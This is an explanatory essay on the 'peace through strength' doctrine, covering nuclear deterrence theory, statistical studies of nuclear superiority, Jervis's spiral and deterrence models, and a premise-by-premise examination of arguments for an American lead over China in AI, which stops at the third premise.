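# "Peace through strength" and the case for racing to AI dominance

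## What "peace through strength" means and how it was used in the Cold War

"Peace through strength" is the doctrine that military strength keeps the peace by deterring attack. American politicians made it a Cold War slogan, and the same reasoning now appears in arguments about whether a state is safer if it gets far ahead of its rivals in artificial intelligence (AI). The goal in those arguments is often superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Developers work towards it using compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to get or stay ahead of a rival, and accepting added risk to do so. People who argue for or against a race rely heavily on the history of nuclear weapons, but they do not always take the same idea from it, because the slogan covers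 several.

### The maxim and the slogan

The idea is much older than the phrase. In the fourth or fifth century, Vegetius wrote in a manual addressed to a Roman emperor, "he who desires peace, let him prepare for war" (translated in *Selection from Vegetius' de re militari, Book III*). He reasoned that nobody dares to challenge or harm an opponent "whom he realises will win if he fights". By preparation he mostly meant training, and he warned in the same book that overly large armies had been destroyed more often by their own size than by the enemy's courage.

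The Electronic Manipulus florum's *Bellum ah*, a page in an online edition of a medieval book of quotations, gives the medieval wording beside the ancient one, and both have *qui desiderat pacem*, "he who desires peace". The shorter *si vis pacem, para bellum* ("if you want peace, prepare for war") is a later adaptation that leaves out the reason, which ends in Latin with *quem intellegit superiorem esse si pugnet* ("whom he realises to be superior if he fights"). *Intellegit* means that the would-be attacker has to realise how strong the other side is, and *superiorem* means that the other side has to be stronger than the attacker, not just strong.

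The English slogan dates from the 1930s. In November 1936, supporters of Neville Chamberlain, soon to be British prime minister, launched a campaign that The Times reported under the words "Peace through strength and unity in our Empire". In February 1939, Chamberlain defended a huge rearmament programme as a policy of "peace through strength". War broke out that September. The episode is weak evidence for or against the policy, because the failure could be due to the policy itself or to Britain arming too late. Some American isolationists then used the phrase to argue for staying out of the war.

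President Harry Truman applied the phrase to the new NATO alliance on 4 April 1951, describing a force whose object was "to maintain peace through strength". Both American parties used the phrase until the early 1960s. Barry Goldwater's 1964 presidential campaign tied it to the Republicans, who spent about $5 million on television advertisements for his foreign policy. Ronald Reagan used it against Jimmy Carter in 1980, arguing that Carter's weakness invited attack. Every Republican platform since then has included the phrase.

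### How strength deters

The argument for peace through strength is that rivals attack when they expect to gain by it, so a country can keep the peace by being visibly strong enough to remove that expectation.

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect it to fail or to bring losses that are too great. Let *p* be the attacker's estimate of its chance of success, *B* the benefit of success, *C* the losses it expects, and *Q* the value it places on leaving things as they are. Attack looks worthwhile when *p* × *B* − *C* is greater than *Q*. Strength can deter an attack by raising *C* or lowering *p*.

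The strategist Glenn Snyder named these two routes in 1960. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, a Stimson Center report by Preble and Ruiz (2026), uses his scheme as its starting point. Deterrence by punishment is a threat to retaliate after the act. A submarine carrying nuclear missiles cannot stop an invasion, but it can destroy the invader's cities in response. Deterrence by denial is a threat to make the act fail, as a minefield or a well-manned border does. Snyder also described deterrence by reward, which acts on *Q* by making it more attractive for the rival to hold back.

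The slogan leaves out *Q*. In 1960 Thomas Schelling, an economist whose books shaped much of nuclear strategy, pointed out that a threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only if it comes with an implied promise not to destroy an enemy who complies. A government that expects an attack whatever it does sees little value in waiting, so arming against it may frighten it into striking. This is an instance of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe.

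Even against a plain aggressor, strength deters only under three conditions. The defender must have the capability to carry out its threat. The threat must be credible, meaning that the rival believes the defender would carry it out. The defender must also communicate the threat, because a weapon cannot deter a rival who does not know about it. Vegetius includes this last condition with the word *intellegit*. Credibility gave American planners the most trouble. Few people doubt that a state would retaliate for its own destruction, but a promise to protect an ally is easier to doubt. Preble and Ruiz recall the old question of whether an American president would trade Boston for Berlin. More warheads do not obviously answer it, since the doubt is about willingness.

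### Enough, as much, or more

"Peace through strength" can mean any of three levels of strength: sufficiency (enough to deter a rival), parity (as much as the rival has), or superiority (clearly more usable power than the rival has). A speaker can therefore defend the slogan by arguing for sufficiency, then ask for a budget that only superiority would justify.

The case for sufficiency is strong for nuclear weapons. If enough of a state's weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's society, the attacker already stands to lose everything it values, so doubling the surviving force would not add to the threat. Bernard Brodie, one of the first theorists of nuclear strategy, concluded in 1959 that deterrence "does not depend on superiority". He thought people who believed otherwise were confusing the capacity to deter with the capacity to win a war. Preble and Ruiz consider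 a force sufficient if it can survive and inflict unacceptable retaliation whatever the adversary does first.

When two rivals both pass that threshold, the result is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, protected this condition by limiting defences. If one side built a shield that could not stop a full attack but could stop weakened retaliation after a first strike, the other side could no longer count on its deterrent. It would build more missiles to get through the shield, and in a crisis it would have a reason to fire them before they were destroyed. The treaty therefore banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles and allowed each country two sites with at most 100 interceptors per site. A 1974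 protocol cut this to one site. Both governments largely gave up on denial and relied on punishment. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

Some politicians, including Senator Henry Jackson, wanted parity. In 1972 Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that future arms treaties not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The demand concerned international standing and bargaining power as much as deterrence, since a smaller force can still deter an attack if enough of it would survive to retaliate.

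The idea of nuclear superiority has a long history in American policy. NSC 68, the 1950 government paper that made the case for a large Cold War build-up, discussed American atomic superiority, and fears of falling behind were a recurring theme in the election campaigns of 1960 and 1980. Reagan won the 1980 election, but he told Congress in January 1984 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, is the fullest recent defence of superiority. Kroenig later sat on a bipartisan congressional commission on nuclear posture, which concluded in 2023 that facing Russia and China together requires an American force "either larger in size, different in composition, or both".

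Preble and Ruiz treat the commission's report as evidence that the idea of superiority shapes policy, but the quoted words fit sufficiency about as well. How many weapons are enough depends on how many a rival can destroy before launch and how many rivals a state must deter at once. A state may therefore need to add weapons just to keep a force that can survive an attack. But a rival watching the build-up sees the same missiles whether they are meant for sufficiency or superiority. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argued in 2006 that the United States had reached or was close to nuclear primacy, acknowledged that an adversary afraid of a first strike might act rashly.

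Advocates of superiority usually expect it to help with compellence as well as deterrence. Compellence means using threats to make a rival do something or stop doing something. It is harder than deterrence because the rival must yield in public, whereas a rival that is deterred from attacking gives up nothing it holds and can pretend it never meant to attack. It is also harder because few demands are worth a nuclear war to the state that makes them.

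### Two studies of nuclear superiority

In January 2013, *International Organization* published two statistical studies that seemed to reach opposite conclusions about this. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) started from the theory of brinkmanship. According to that theory, when both sides can retaliate, neither can sensibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. Each can still let a crisis grow more dangerous, and the side willing to run the greater risk prevails unless the crisis ends in disaster. Kroenig added that a state with a larger arsenal expects less damage from a war and so will accept more risk.

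Suppose, for illustration, that a leader values backing down at 0, winning at 10 and nuclear war at −1,000. Standing firm is worthwhile as long as the chance of war stays below 10 in 1,010, or about 1%. If superiority halves the damage, to −500, the limit rises to 10 in 510, or about 2%. The logic is sound, but it requires leaders who can tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk in the middle of a crisis. Preble and Ruiz also argue from transcripts and declassified documents that the leaders in charge did not experience superiority as leverage. They see a contradiction, too, in defending attacks on weapons while measuring the harm of war in deaths. This objection is weaker, because destroying a rival's missiles on the ground is one way to reduce deaths at home.

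Kroenig tested the theory on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, drawn from a standard catalogue, the International Crisis Behavior dataset. He split the crises into pairs of opponents and counted each pair once from each side, which gave 52 observations. States with the larger arsenal achieved their basic goals 53% of the time, compared with 15% for states with the smaller one. In many crises, neither side succeeded. The association held in regressions that controlled for conventional military power and for which states get into nuclear crises.

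In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied demands instead of crises, using Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats dataset of 210 threats between 1918 and 2001. In each case, a state demanded a change in the status quo and backed the demand with a threat of force. Their regressions found that having nuclear weapons did not make a state's target more likely to comply. Conventional superiority and the stakes of the dispute did not predict success either. Only a show of force during the crisis did so consistently. Preble and Ruiz report that, in Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, nuclear states succeeded in 16% of their coercive attempts against non-nuclear opponents, compared with 33% for states without nuclear weapons.

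Their first reason was that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, so a target need not fear that the nuclear state will take what it wants by force. Their second was that carrying out the threat would be far worse for the nuclear state than losing most disputes.

The two sides then debated the findings on the blog *Duck of Minerva*. Kroenig (2013) thought the compellence dataset must be faulty because some tables in its online appendix implied that militarily weaker states make more successful threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, replied that data should be judged by how researchers collected them, and that weak states have good reasons to resist strong ones, such as protecting their reputation. Those reasons explain why strong states' threats fail, but don't fully explain why weak states' threats would succeed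 more often.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's criticisms of the rival study were more damaging. They argued that counting each pair of countries from both sides reports one event twice. They also objected to comparing arsenals pair by pair. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union prevailed over the United States, Britain and France, although the American arsenal was larger than the Soviet one. Splitting the crisis into pairs produced four observations in which the Soviet Union had superiority over Britain or France, so a case that contradicted the theory was counted as support for it. When Sechser and Fuhrmann credited allies with each other's weapons, the effect of superiority disappeared.

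Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, replied that pooling allied arsenals misrepresents the 1956 Suez crisis, when Washington pressed Britain and France to withdraw. The core result also held without the states that had a nuclear-armed protector. Counting crises avoids the double counting, and by that count at least one superior state achieved its goals in 11 of the 20 crises, while at least one inferior state did in 4. This answers the complaint about inflated numbers, but there are so few cases that moving three crises from one group to the other would narrow the gap to 8 against 7.

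Some of the recorded wins are open to doubt. The dataset records a win for the United States over the Soviet Union in the Congo in 1964, when American aircraft helped Belgian paratroopers rescue hostages. Sechser and Fuhrmann note that Washington made no demand of Moscow, and Moscow conceded nothing. The dataset also counts the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an American victory, although President Kennedy privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement.

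The two studies disagree in large part because they measured different things. One compared the sizes of arsenals in confrontations between nuclear powers and counted any achieved goal as a success, including keeping what a state already had. The other compared nuclear with non-nuclear states and counted only compliance with demands. Both findings could be true, since a larger arsenal might help a state hold its ground but not help it extract concessions. Kroenig doubts that deterrence and compellence can be separated so clearly. The Cuban missile crisis looks like deterrence if the status quo is the day before the Soviet missiles arrived, and like compellence if it is the day after.

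Later research has not settled whether nuclear superiority helps states. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, described the statistical results as conflicting. *Threading the Needle* (2025) limits the benefit to states that are resisting coercion, have weak conventional forces and hold a large nuclear advantage. According to the paper, such states tend to make nuclear threats as a last resort.

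Both datasets also omit any attacks that strength prevented, because they record a crisis or threat only after one side has challenged another. The studies can therefore help explain who gets their way in a confrontation, but they can't test whether superiority makes confrontations rarer, which is the claim behind "peace through strength". That depends on how the weaker side reacts to the other's superiority.

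## The spiral model: when arming provokes the rival

A weaker state may respond to a rival's superiority by giving up any thought of attack or by arming in turn. In chapter 3 of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two accounts of how wars begin that imply these opposite reactions. In the spiral model, states that want only security provoke each other by arming. In the deterrence model, war begins because an aggressor doubts the defender's strength or resolve.

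### How a spiral works

The spiral model starts from the security dilemma. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, writing in H-Diplo's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), trace the concept to the political scientist John Herz in 1950. Herz reasoned that states gather power because they have no world government to protect them, and that this frightens others into doing the same. In 1951 the historian Herbert Butterfield called a similar condition "Hobbesian fear". According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, a study of Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming it, but Herz disagreed.

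Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states have few ways to protect themselves without threatening others, unlike a householder, who can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do so could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade and colonies.

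Suppose countries A and B both want only to keep what they have. A builds more weapons to be safe. A's leaders know they don't plan to attack, and they assume B's leaders know it too. B's leaders can see the weapons but not the intentions, so they build more of their own. A's leaders take this as proof of hostility, because they think B had nothing to fear and so no innocent reason to arm. A then builds still more. B's leaders reason about A the same way, and both countries end up poorer and less safe.

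Jervis found the second step of this reasoning in a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and he applied a proverb to any nation that felt threatened by it, "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By this logic, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of Soviet aggression. Leaders who think this way also tend to believe that new weapons have no drawback except their price, so they buy more when in doubt.

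MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, course notes on Jervis's chapter, gives a psychological reason for the mistake. Leaders tend to think circumstances forced them to act aggressively, and they assume the other side knows this. Schoolbooks that leave out a country's past wrongs make the mistake worse, because people who never learned of those wrongs can't see why a neighbour is resentful.

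Not every spiral needs a mistake. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* criticises the 1976 book for failing to separate blunders from tragedies. In 1950, American forces advanced towards China's border with Korea because officials in Washington did not realise that China saw a vital interest in keeping them away. A better understanding of Chinese fears might have prevented this blunder. In a tragic spiral, a government knows its weapons will alarm the rival but sees no other way to be safe. More empathy would not help, because both sides already understand the problem. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that when mistakes do drive a conflict, public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones can lead to a conflict trap.

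### The deterrence model and its opposite remedy

In the deterrence model, a state gives in to a demand in the hope of satisfying its rival, but the rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the state finally decides to stand firm, the rival does not believe the warning, goes too far and starts a war. The remedy is to refuse early and visibly, whereas in the spiral model it is to conciliate and reassure.

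Jervis concluded that neither model is always right, because the correct policy depends on the rival's intentions. Firmness towards a frightened state confirms its fears, and concessions to an aggressor encourage it. But the two kinds of state can behave in much the same way, since both buy weapons and complain about the other side's. The SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a collection of study notes, quotes Jervis's advice that people debating such policies should ask themselves what behaviour by the adversary would count against their own view. Someone who treats Soviet objections as proof of guilt, and would treat Soviet silence as consent, could not name any.

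The course notes add that threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it is testing whether others have noticed. Concessions are less risky when the rival's claim is legitimate, since they set a narrower precedent. They are more dangerous when they give the rival something that makes its next conquest easier, such as territory or industry.

Glaser (1992) warned in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that the name "deterrence model" causes confusion. Deterrence theory in general makes few assumptions about how much a rival wants to expand or how it will interpret a concession. The deterrence model assumes that the rival is highly expansionist, knows the defender is not, and will take any concession as weakness. A person can reject all three assumptions and still believe that a threat of retaliation prevents attacks.

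### An example with numbers

A game with invented payoffs helps show how the same build-up can be harmful against one rival and necessary against another. Two states each choose to arm or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both arm, each gets 2. If only one arms, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both like mutual restraint best, so neither wants to cheat. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none runs off after a rabbit.

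Let *p* be one state's estimate of the chance that the other will restrain itself. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, while arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must exceed 2/3.

At *p* = 0.8, restraint is worth 3.2 and arming 2.8, so B holds back. Suppose A then builds up its forces and B's estimate falls to 0.6. Restraint is now worth 2.4 to B and arming 2.6, so B arms, although its preferences haven't changed. Once A expects this, it should arm too, and each state gets 2 instead of 4.

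Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) identifies a gap in Jervis's argument here. The build-up gives B reason to trust A less only if an aggressor would be more likely to build up than a state that wants only security. Suppose B starts out 80% sure that A wants only security and will restrain itself in future. An aggressor would certainly build up, and a security-seeking state would do so three times in eight. After the build-up, the chance that A wants only security is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2), or 60%. If both kinds of state were equally likely to build up, B's estimate would stay at 80%. A build-up therefore damages trust most when it goes beyond what a frightened state would need, which is a problem for any state that seeks superiority when a smaller force would deter.

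If a state's payoff for arming alone rises from 3 to 5, arming becomes its best choice whatever the rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival arms. Glaser calls a state with these preferences "greedy", meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than security. No reassurance will change its choice, so the rival should arm as well. When both states have these preferences, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Jervis noted that cooperation is still possible if such a game repeats indefinitely, because a state that cheats can lose the benefits of later cooperation.

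The numbers also understate how hard it is to tell the two kinds of state apart. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* points out that a state seeking only security may come to see expansion as useful once it faces a greedy rival, and its preferences then look like the rival's.

A state can also make restraint safer without raising trust. If being caught unarmed does less harm, so that the payoff from restraint alone rises from 0 to 1, the required *p* falls from 2/3 to 1/2. B would then hold back even when *p* is 0.6. For this reason, some American analysts in the late 1950s and early 1960s thought both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better against attack.

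### When arming threatens others, and when it does not

How dangerous it is to be caught unprepared depends partly on technology and geography, which Jervis reduced to two variables in his 1978 article. One is whether offence has the advantage over defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of offence, an arms race tends to slow, because each side can restore its security with a smaller increase than the one that alarmed it. If striking first brings a large advantage, a crisis can turn into war even when neither side wanted one.

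The other variable is whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. If they can, a state that wants only security can buy weapons without alarming anyone, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by what it buys. The two variables combine into four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | A security dilemma exists, but states can often be safe together |
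| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and there is some warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms |

Jervis thought most of history came closest to the world in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive arms look alike. Fortifications made attack difficult, but the armies that supported them could also invade a neighbour.

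Nuclear weapons reverse some of the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive." Under mutual assured destruction, a weapon counted as offensive if it weakened the other side's ability to retaliate, so a shield over cities was offensive. Missiles on submarines were defensive, because in 1978 they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could not find other submarines. One side could build as many as it liked without giving the other a military reason to respond. Submarine missiles have since become far more accurate, so the distinction is weaker now.

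Jervis saw that beliefs could spoil this arrangement. If leaders think nuclear superiority gives an advantage in a crisis, the side with more weapons may stand firmer and the other may yield. He answered that the United States could weaken this effect by insisting that extra weapons made no difference. That would work only if the rival believed it, and a government that kept buying extra weapons would find it hard to persuade its rival.

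In a 1992 article, Glaser argued that Jervis's two models leave out a rival that is both greedy and frightened. The rival in the deterrence model is greedy but secure, and the one in the spiral model is frightened but not greedy. Threats may restrain a greedy and frightened state's greed while increasing its fear, and concessions may do the reverse. If technology allows, the best policy towards such a state is to have forces that can defeat its aggression without threatening its survival. Glaser also suggested that a military policy may work by strengthening one faction in the rival's government, without changing any leader's mind.

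### 1914 and the 1930s

Europe before the First World War is the usual example of the spiral model, and it comes close to Jervis's doubly dangerous world. Otto von Bismarck's quick victories in the previous century had convinced governments that attacking was worthwhile. They expected the next war to be short and responded sharply to each other's arms budgets. During the 1914 crisis, leaders on both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilisation. Germany lay between France and Russia and could not hold off both, so it planned to defeat one quickly and then turn on the other. This plan threatened both neighbours even if its purpose was defensive.

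These beliefs about attack were wrong. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thought that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Leaders who misjudge weapons can therefore create the conditions for a spiral even when those weapons favour defence.

Some historians hold that Germany wanted expansion and deliberately provoked the war. Glaser replied that this does not refute the spiral model unless German leaders wanted war for reasons other than insecurity. The reply is logically correct, but it makes the model hard to test, because nearly every conqueror can claim to have sought safety. Jervis admitted that his theory could not easily explain how the same powers had avoided war in a series of earlier crises.

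Hitler's Germany fits the deterrence model much better. British leaders believed that needless mistrust had helped cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis judged that this policy would have suited a Germany content with its position, but it "helped destroy Europe". Britain and France expected defence to dominate the next war, and their forces posed little danger to Germany. Germany therefore had most of the reassurance that the spiral model recommends, but this failed because Hitler wanted far more than security.

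A firm threat might not have been enough either. According to Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception*, Hitler thought in September 1939 that Britain and France would go to war over Poland, but he was not convinced that they would carry on after its defeat. British leaders had argued over whether a sound economy or a larger army would deter him, but neither side tried hard enough to learn how he saw the matter. The Allies needed to convince him that they would fight a long war, and more weapons alone would not have done that.

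### The Cold War and Reagan's build-up

In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis recalled that he had given different answers over the years about whether each side's search for security drove the Cold War. His fullest answer is in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), which he wrote after many Soviet documents had become available. He reasoned that if the conflict had been a true security dilemma, the archives should show two governments that were mainly afraid and would have welcomed a stable settlement.

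Jervis found that the United States would gladly have kept the world as it was, but Soviet leaders would not. They expected communism to spread and felt a duty to help it, though they did not plan an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. Stalin also needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. Jervis concluded that the root of the Cold War was "a clash of social systems" and that better diplomacy alone could not have ended it.

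The arms competition was different. From the mid-1960s, Jervis argued, leaders on both sides feared inferiority more than they hoped to gain from superiority. Soviet forces in Europe were larger than necessary and stood ready to attack, so American planners had to assume the worst and developed more nuclear options. Those options threatened the Soviet Union in turn. In his view, the two countries could not both feel safe until their leaders stopped hoping for superiority. A rivalry can therefore stem from a real conflict of aims and still contain a spiral that makes it more dangerous.

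The early 1980s are the hardest period to judge. American military spending rose by about a third in real terms between 1980 and 1985, an increase that began under President Jimmy Carter and continued under Ronald Reagan. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had already told its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. That November, NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise named Able Archer 83. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

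American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. A presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and disagreed, warning that Washington might have taken a serious risk without knowing it. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that Soviet officials never mistook the exercise for an attack. The Soviet alert is consistent with either real fear or ordinary caution during a rival's manoeuvres. In either case, Soviet forces did not strike. Jervis's 2001 essay describes the same pattern in earlier crises, when fear of nuclear war made both superpowers more careful instead of driving them to strike first.

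Reagan seems to have discovered the fear that the spiral model would predict. He wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised by how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech stressing the two countries' common interest in avoiding war. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that the war scare caused this change of course. The timing fits, but Secretary of State George Shultz had been pressing for talks since early 1983, so the scare may only have strengthened a policy already under way.

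Negotiations then made rapid progress, and historians disagree about why. Jervis's essay cites a 1995 exchange between Richard Pipes, who had served on Reagan's staff and thought the hard-liners had been right, and Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat. Garthoff found the causes almost entirely inside the Soviet Union and thought American actions had played a small and mostly harmful part.

The best evidence for Pipes's side concerns medium-range missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out of talks in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe. In January 1985 they agreed to return, although the missiles were still there. The 1987 treaty abolished this whole class of weapons on both sides, much as Reagan had proposed in 1981, when Moscow refused.

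The evidence is weaker for the larger claim that the build-up forced the Soviet Union to spend itself into collapse. Later CIA estimates show no surge in Soviet military spending in response to Reagan's build-up. The most important concessions came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and he had his own reasons for reform, including a failing economy. Jervis held that the Cold War ended only once Gorbachev had stopped seeing world politics as a class struggle. When those concessions came, Reagan was offering talks and reassurance while keeping up the pressure, so the case cannot show what pressure would have achieved alone, or against a Soviet leader who still expected communism to win.

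## The case for American superiority in AI, premise by premise

Americans who argue for getting ahead of China in AI almost all want superiority, but they differ over how much and for how long. The most ambitious goal is a strategic monopoly, meaning enough power over all other states to cancel their nuclear deterrents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early description of it in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that a state with superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, and that a lead of a couple of years "would mean complete dominance".

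The best-known official proposal is the first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. It calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commissioners defined as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. All twelve members voted for the report. They wanted multiyear contracts for AI and data centre companies, and a defence rating that would give AI projects national priority. They stated their goal only as "U.S. AGI leadership", though the comparison suggests a monopoly, since the original Manhattan Project gave the United States sole possession of nuclear weapons for four years. The recommendation does not specify what Washington should do with AGI once it has it.

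The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a broader and vaguer goal of "global dominance", which here means having the largest AI ecosystem, setting the world's standards and collecting the economic and military benefits. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *2028* (2026) for the more limited goal of a 12 to 24 month lead over China by 2028. The company also rejected the word "race" because it implies a finish line.

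The idea of "peace through strength" appears in Anthropic's paper, Aschenbrenner's chapter on China, the commission's recommendation and the introduction to the White House plan, though none of them uses the phrase. Aschenbrenner wrote, "We owe our peace and freedom to American economic and military preeminence", and Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. President Trump made the case more briefly in September 2026, when he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

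The case for any of these goals needs five premises, although a limited lead can make do with weaker versions of some.

### Premise 1: Leading in AI brings decisive power

The strongest version of this premise depends on intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang give an example in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Suppose a company builds an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed and runs 10,000 copies of it. In working time, the copies would equal a million human researchers. If they design better AI researchers, which in turn design better ones, a lead of a few months could grow to many years.

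The leader could then use these systems to develop superweapons, with which it could defeat even a nuclear power without suffering retaliation. Aschenbrenner lists sensors that find the quietest submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

A million AI researchers would speed up research by far less than a million times, because they would get in each other's way and wait for the same experiments. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes a laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root. If that rule held at a much larger scale, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher would make research about 100 times as fast. Slow steps set another limit. If a tenth of the work cannot be sped up, research as a whole can never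 go more than ten times as fast, though even that would fit a decade of progress into a year.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had a technological lead that he puts at 20 to 30 years, and it beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and disarming a nuclear power leaves far less room for error. If a rival has ten missile submarines, and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one before it can fire, the attacker destroys all ten only about 60% of the time. Even at 99% per submarine, at least one survives in roughly one attempt in ten.

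The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks AI's power will arrive too slowly for a short lead to be decisive. His newsletter article *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI, 2026) disputes Anthropic's claim that a government can deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". His research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found that they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies gradually, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He sees similar delays in an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a product, where the team of three engineers for a time spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output.

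This history is good evidence that AI would not quickly bring dominance of a whole economy. It is weaker evidence against AI quickly producing a superweapon, since a government can build one weapon without first reorganising its industry, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. History may also be a poor guide if AI can do much of the work of adoption itself. Ding accepts that self-improving AI could break the pattern but expects organisations to remain slow. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. It probably would not outweigh them without intelligence recursion.

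### Premise 2: The United States can win a lead and hold it

America's lead in computing power is the best support for this premise. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it struggles to make the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also cites a study estimating that with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. More compute allows more experiments, so Anthropic expects the advantage to compound.

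The measured lead in models is much smaller. Anthropic put it at "at least several months" in May 2026. In June, David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put it at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). The research group Epoch AI found open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity skill ("Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber", October 2026). Sebastian Raschka found the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro only about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks ("How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", December 2026).

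These figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend. Epoch AI and Raschka looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Chinese laboratories increasingly keep their best models private. American laboratories have unreleased models too. But none of the estimates comes close to 12 months, so Anthropic's target would require the lead to grow, perhaps to several times its current length.

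The United States has much more compute than China but is only a short time ahead, which Anthropic blames on leaks. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies also rent export-controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover sales and not remote use. They also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, often through thousands of fake accounts. If Anthropic is right, closing these leaks would widen the American lead. But followers may be able to copy ideas easily however many chips the leader has, in which case tighter controls would help less.

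Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could compete by building power stations faster and stealing American algorithms. The Huawei figures are evidence against his optimism about Chinese chips, but theft remains a danger. A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can erase a lead overnight. Parrack cites a 2024 report by RAND, a research institute, to argue that American laboratories are not on course to keep out a hostile state. The White House plan also makes a lead harder to keep by encouraging open-weight American models. These may help American technology become the world standard, but Chinese developers can download them too.

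### Premise 3: The rival is dangerous and the leader can be trusted

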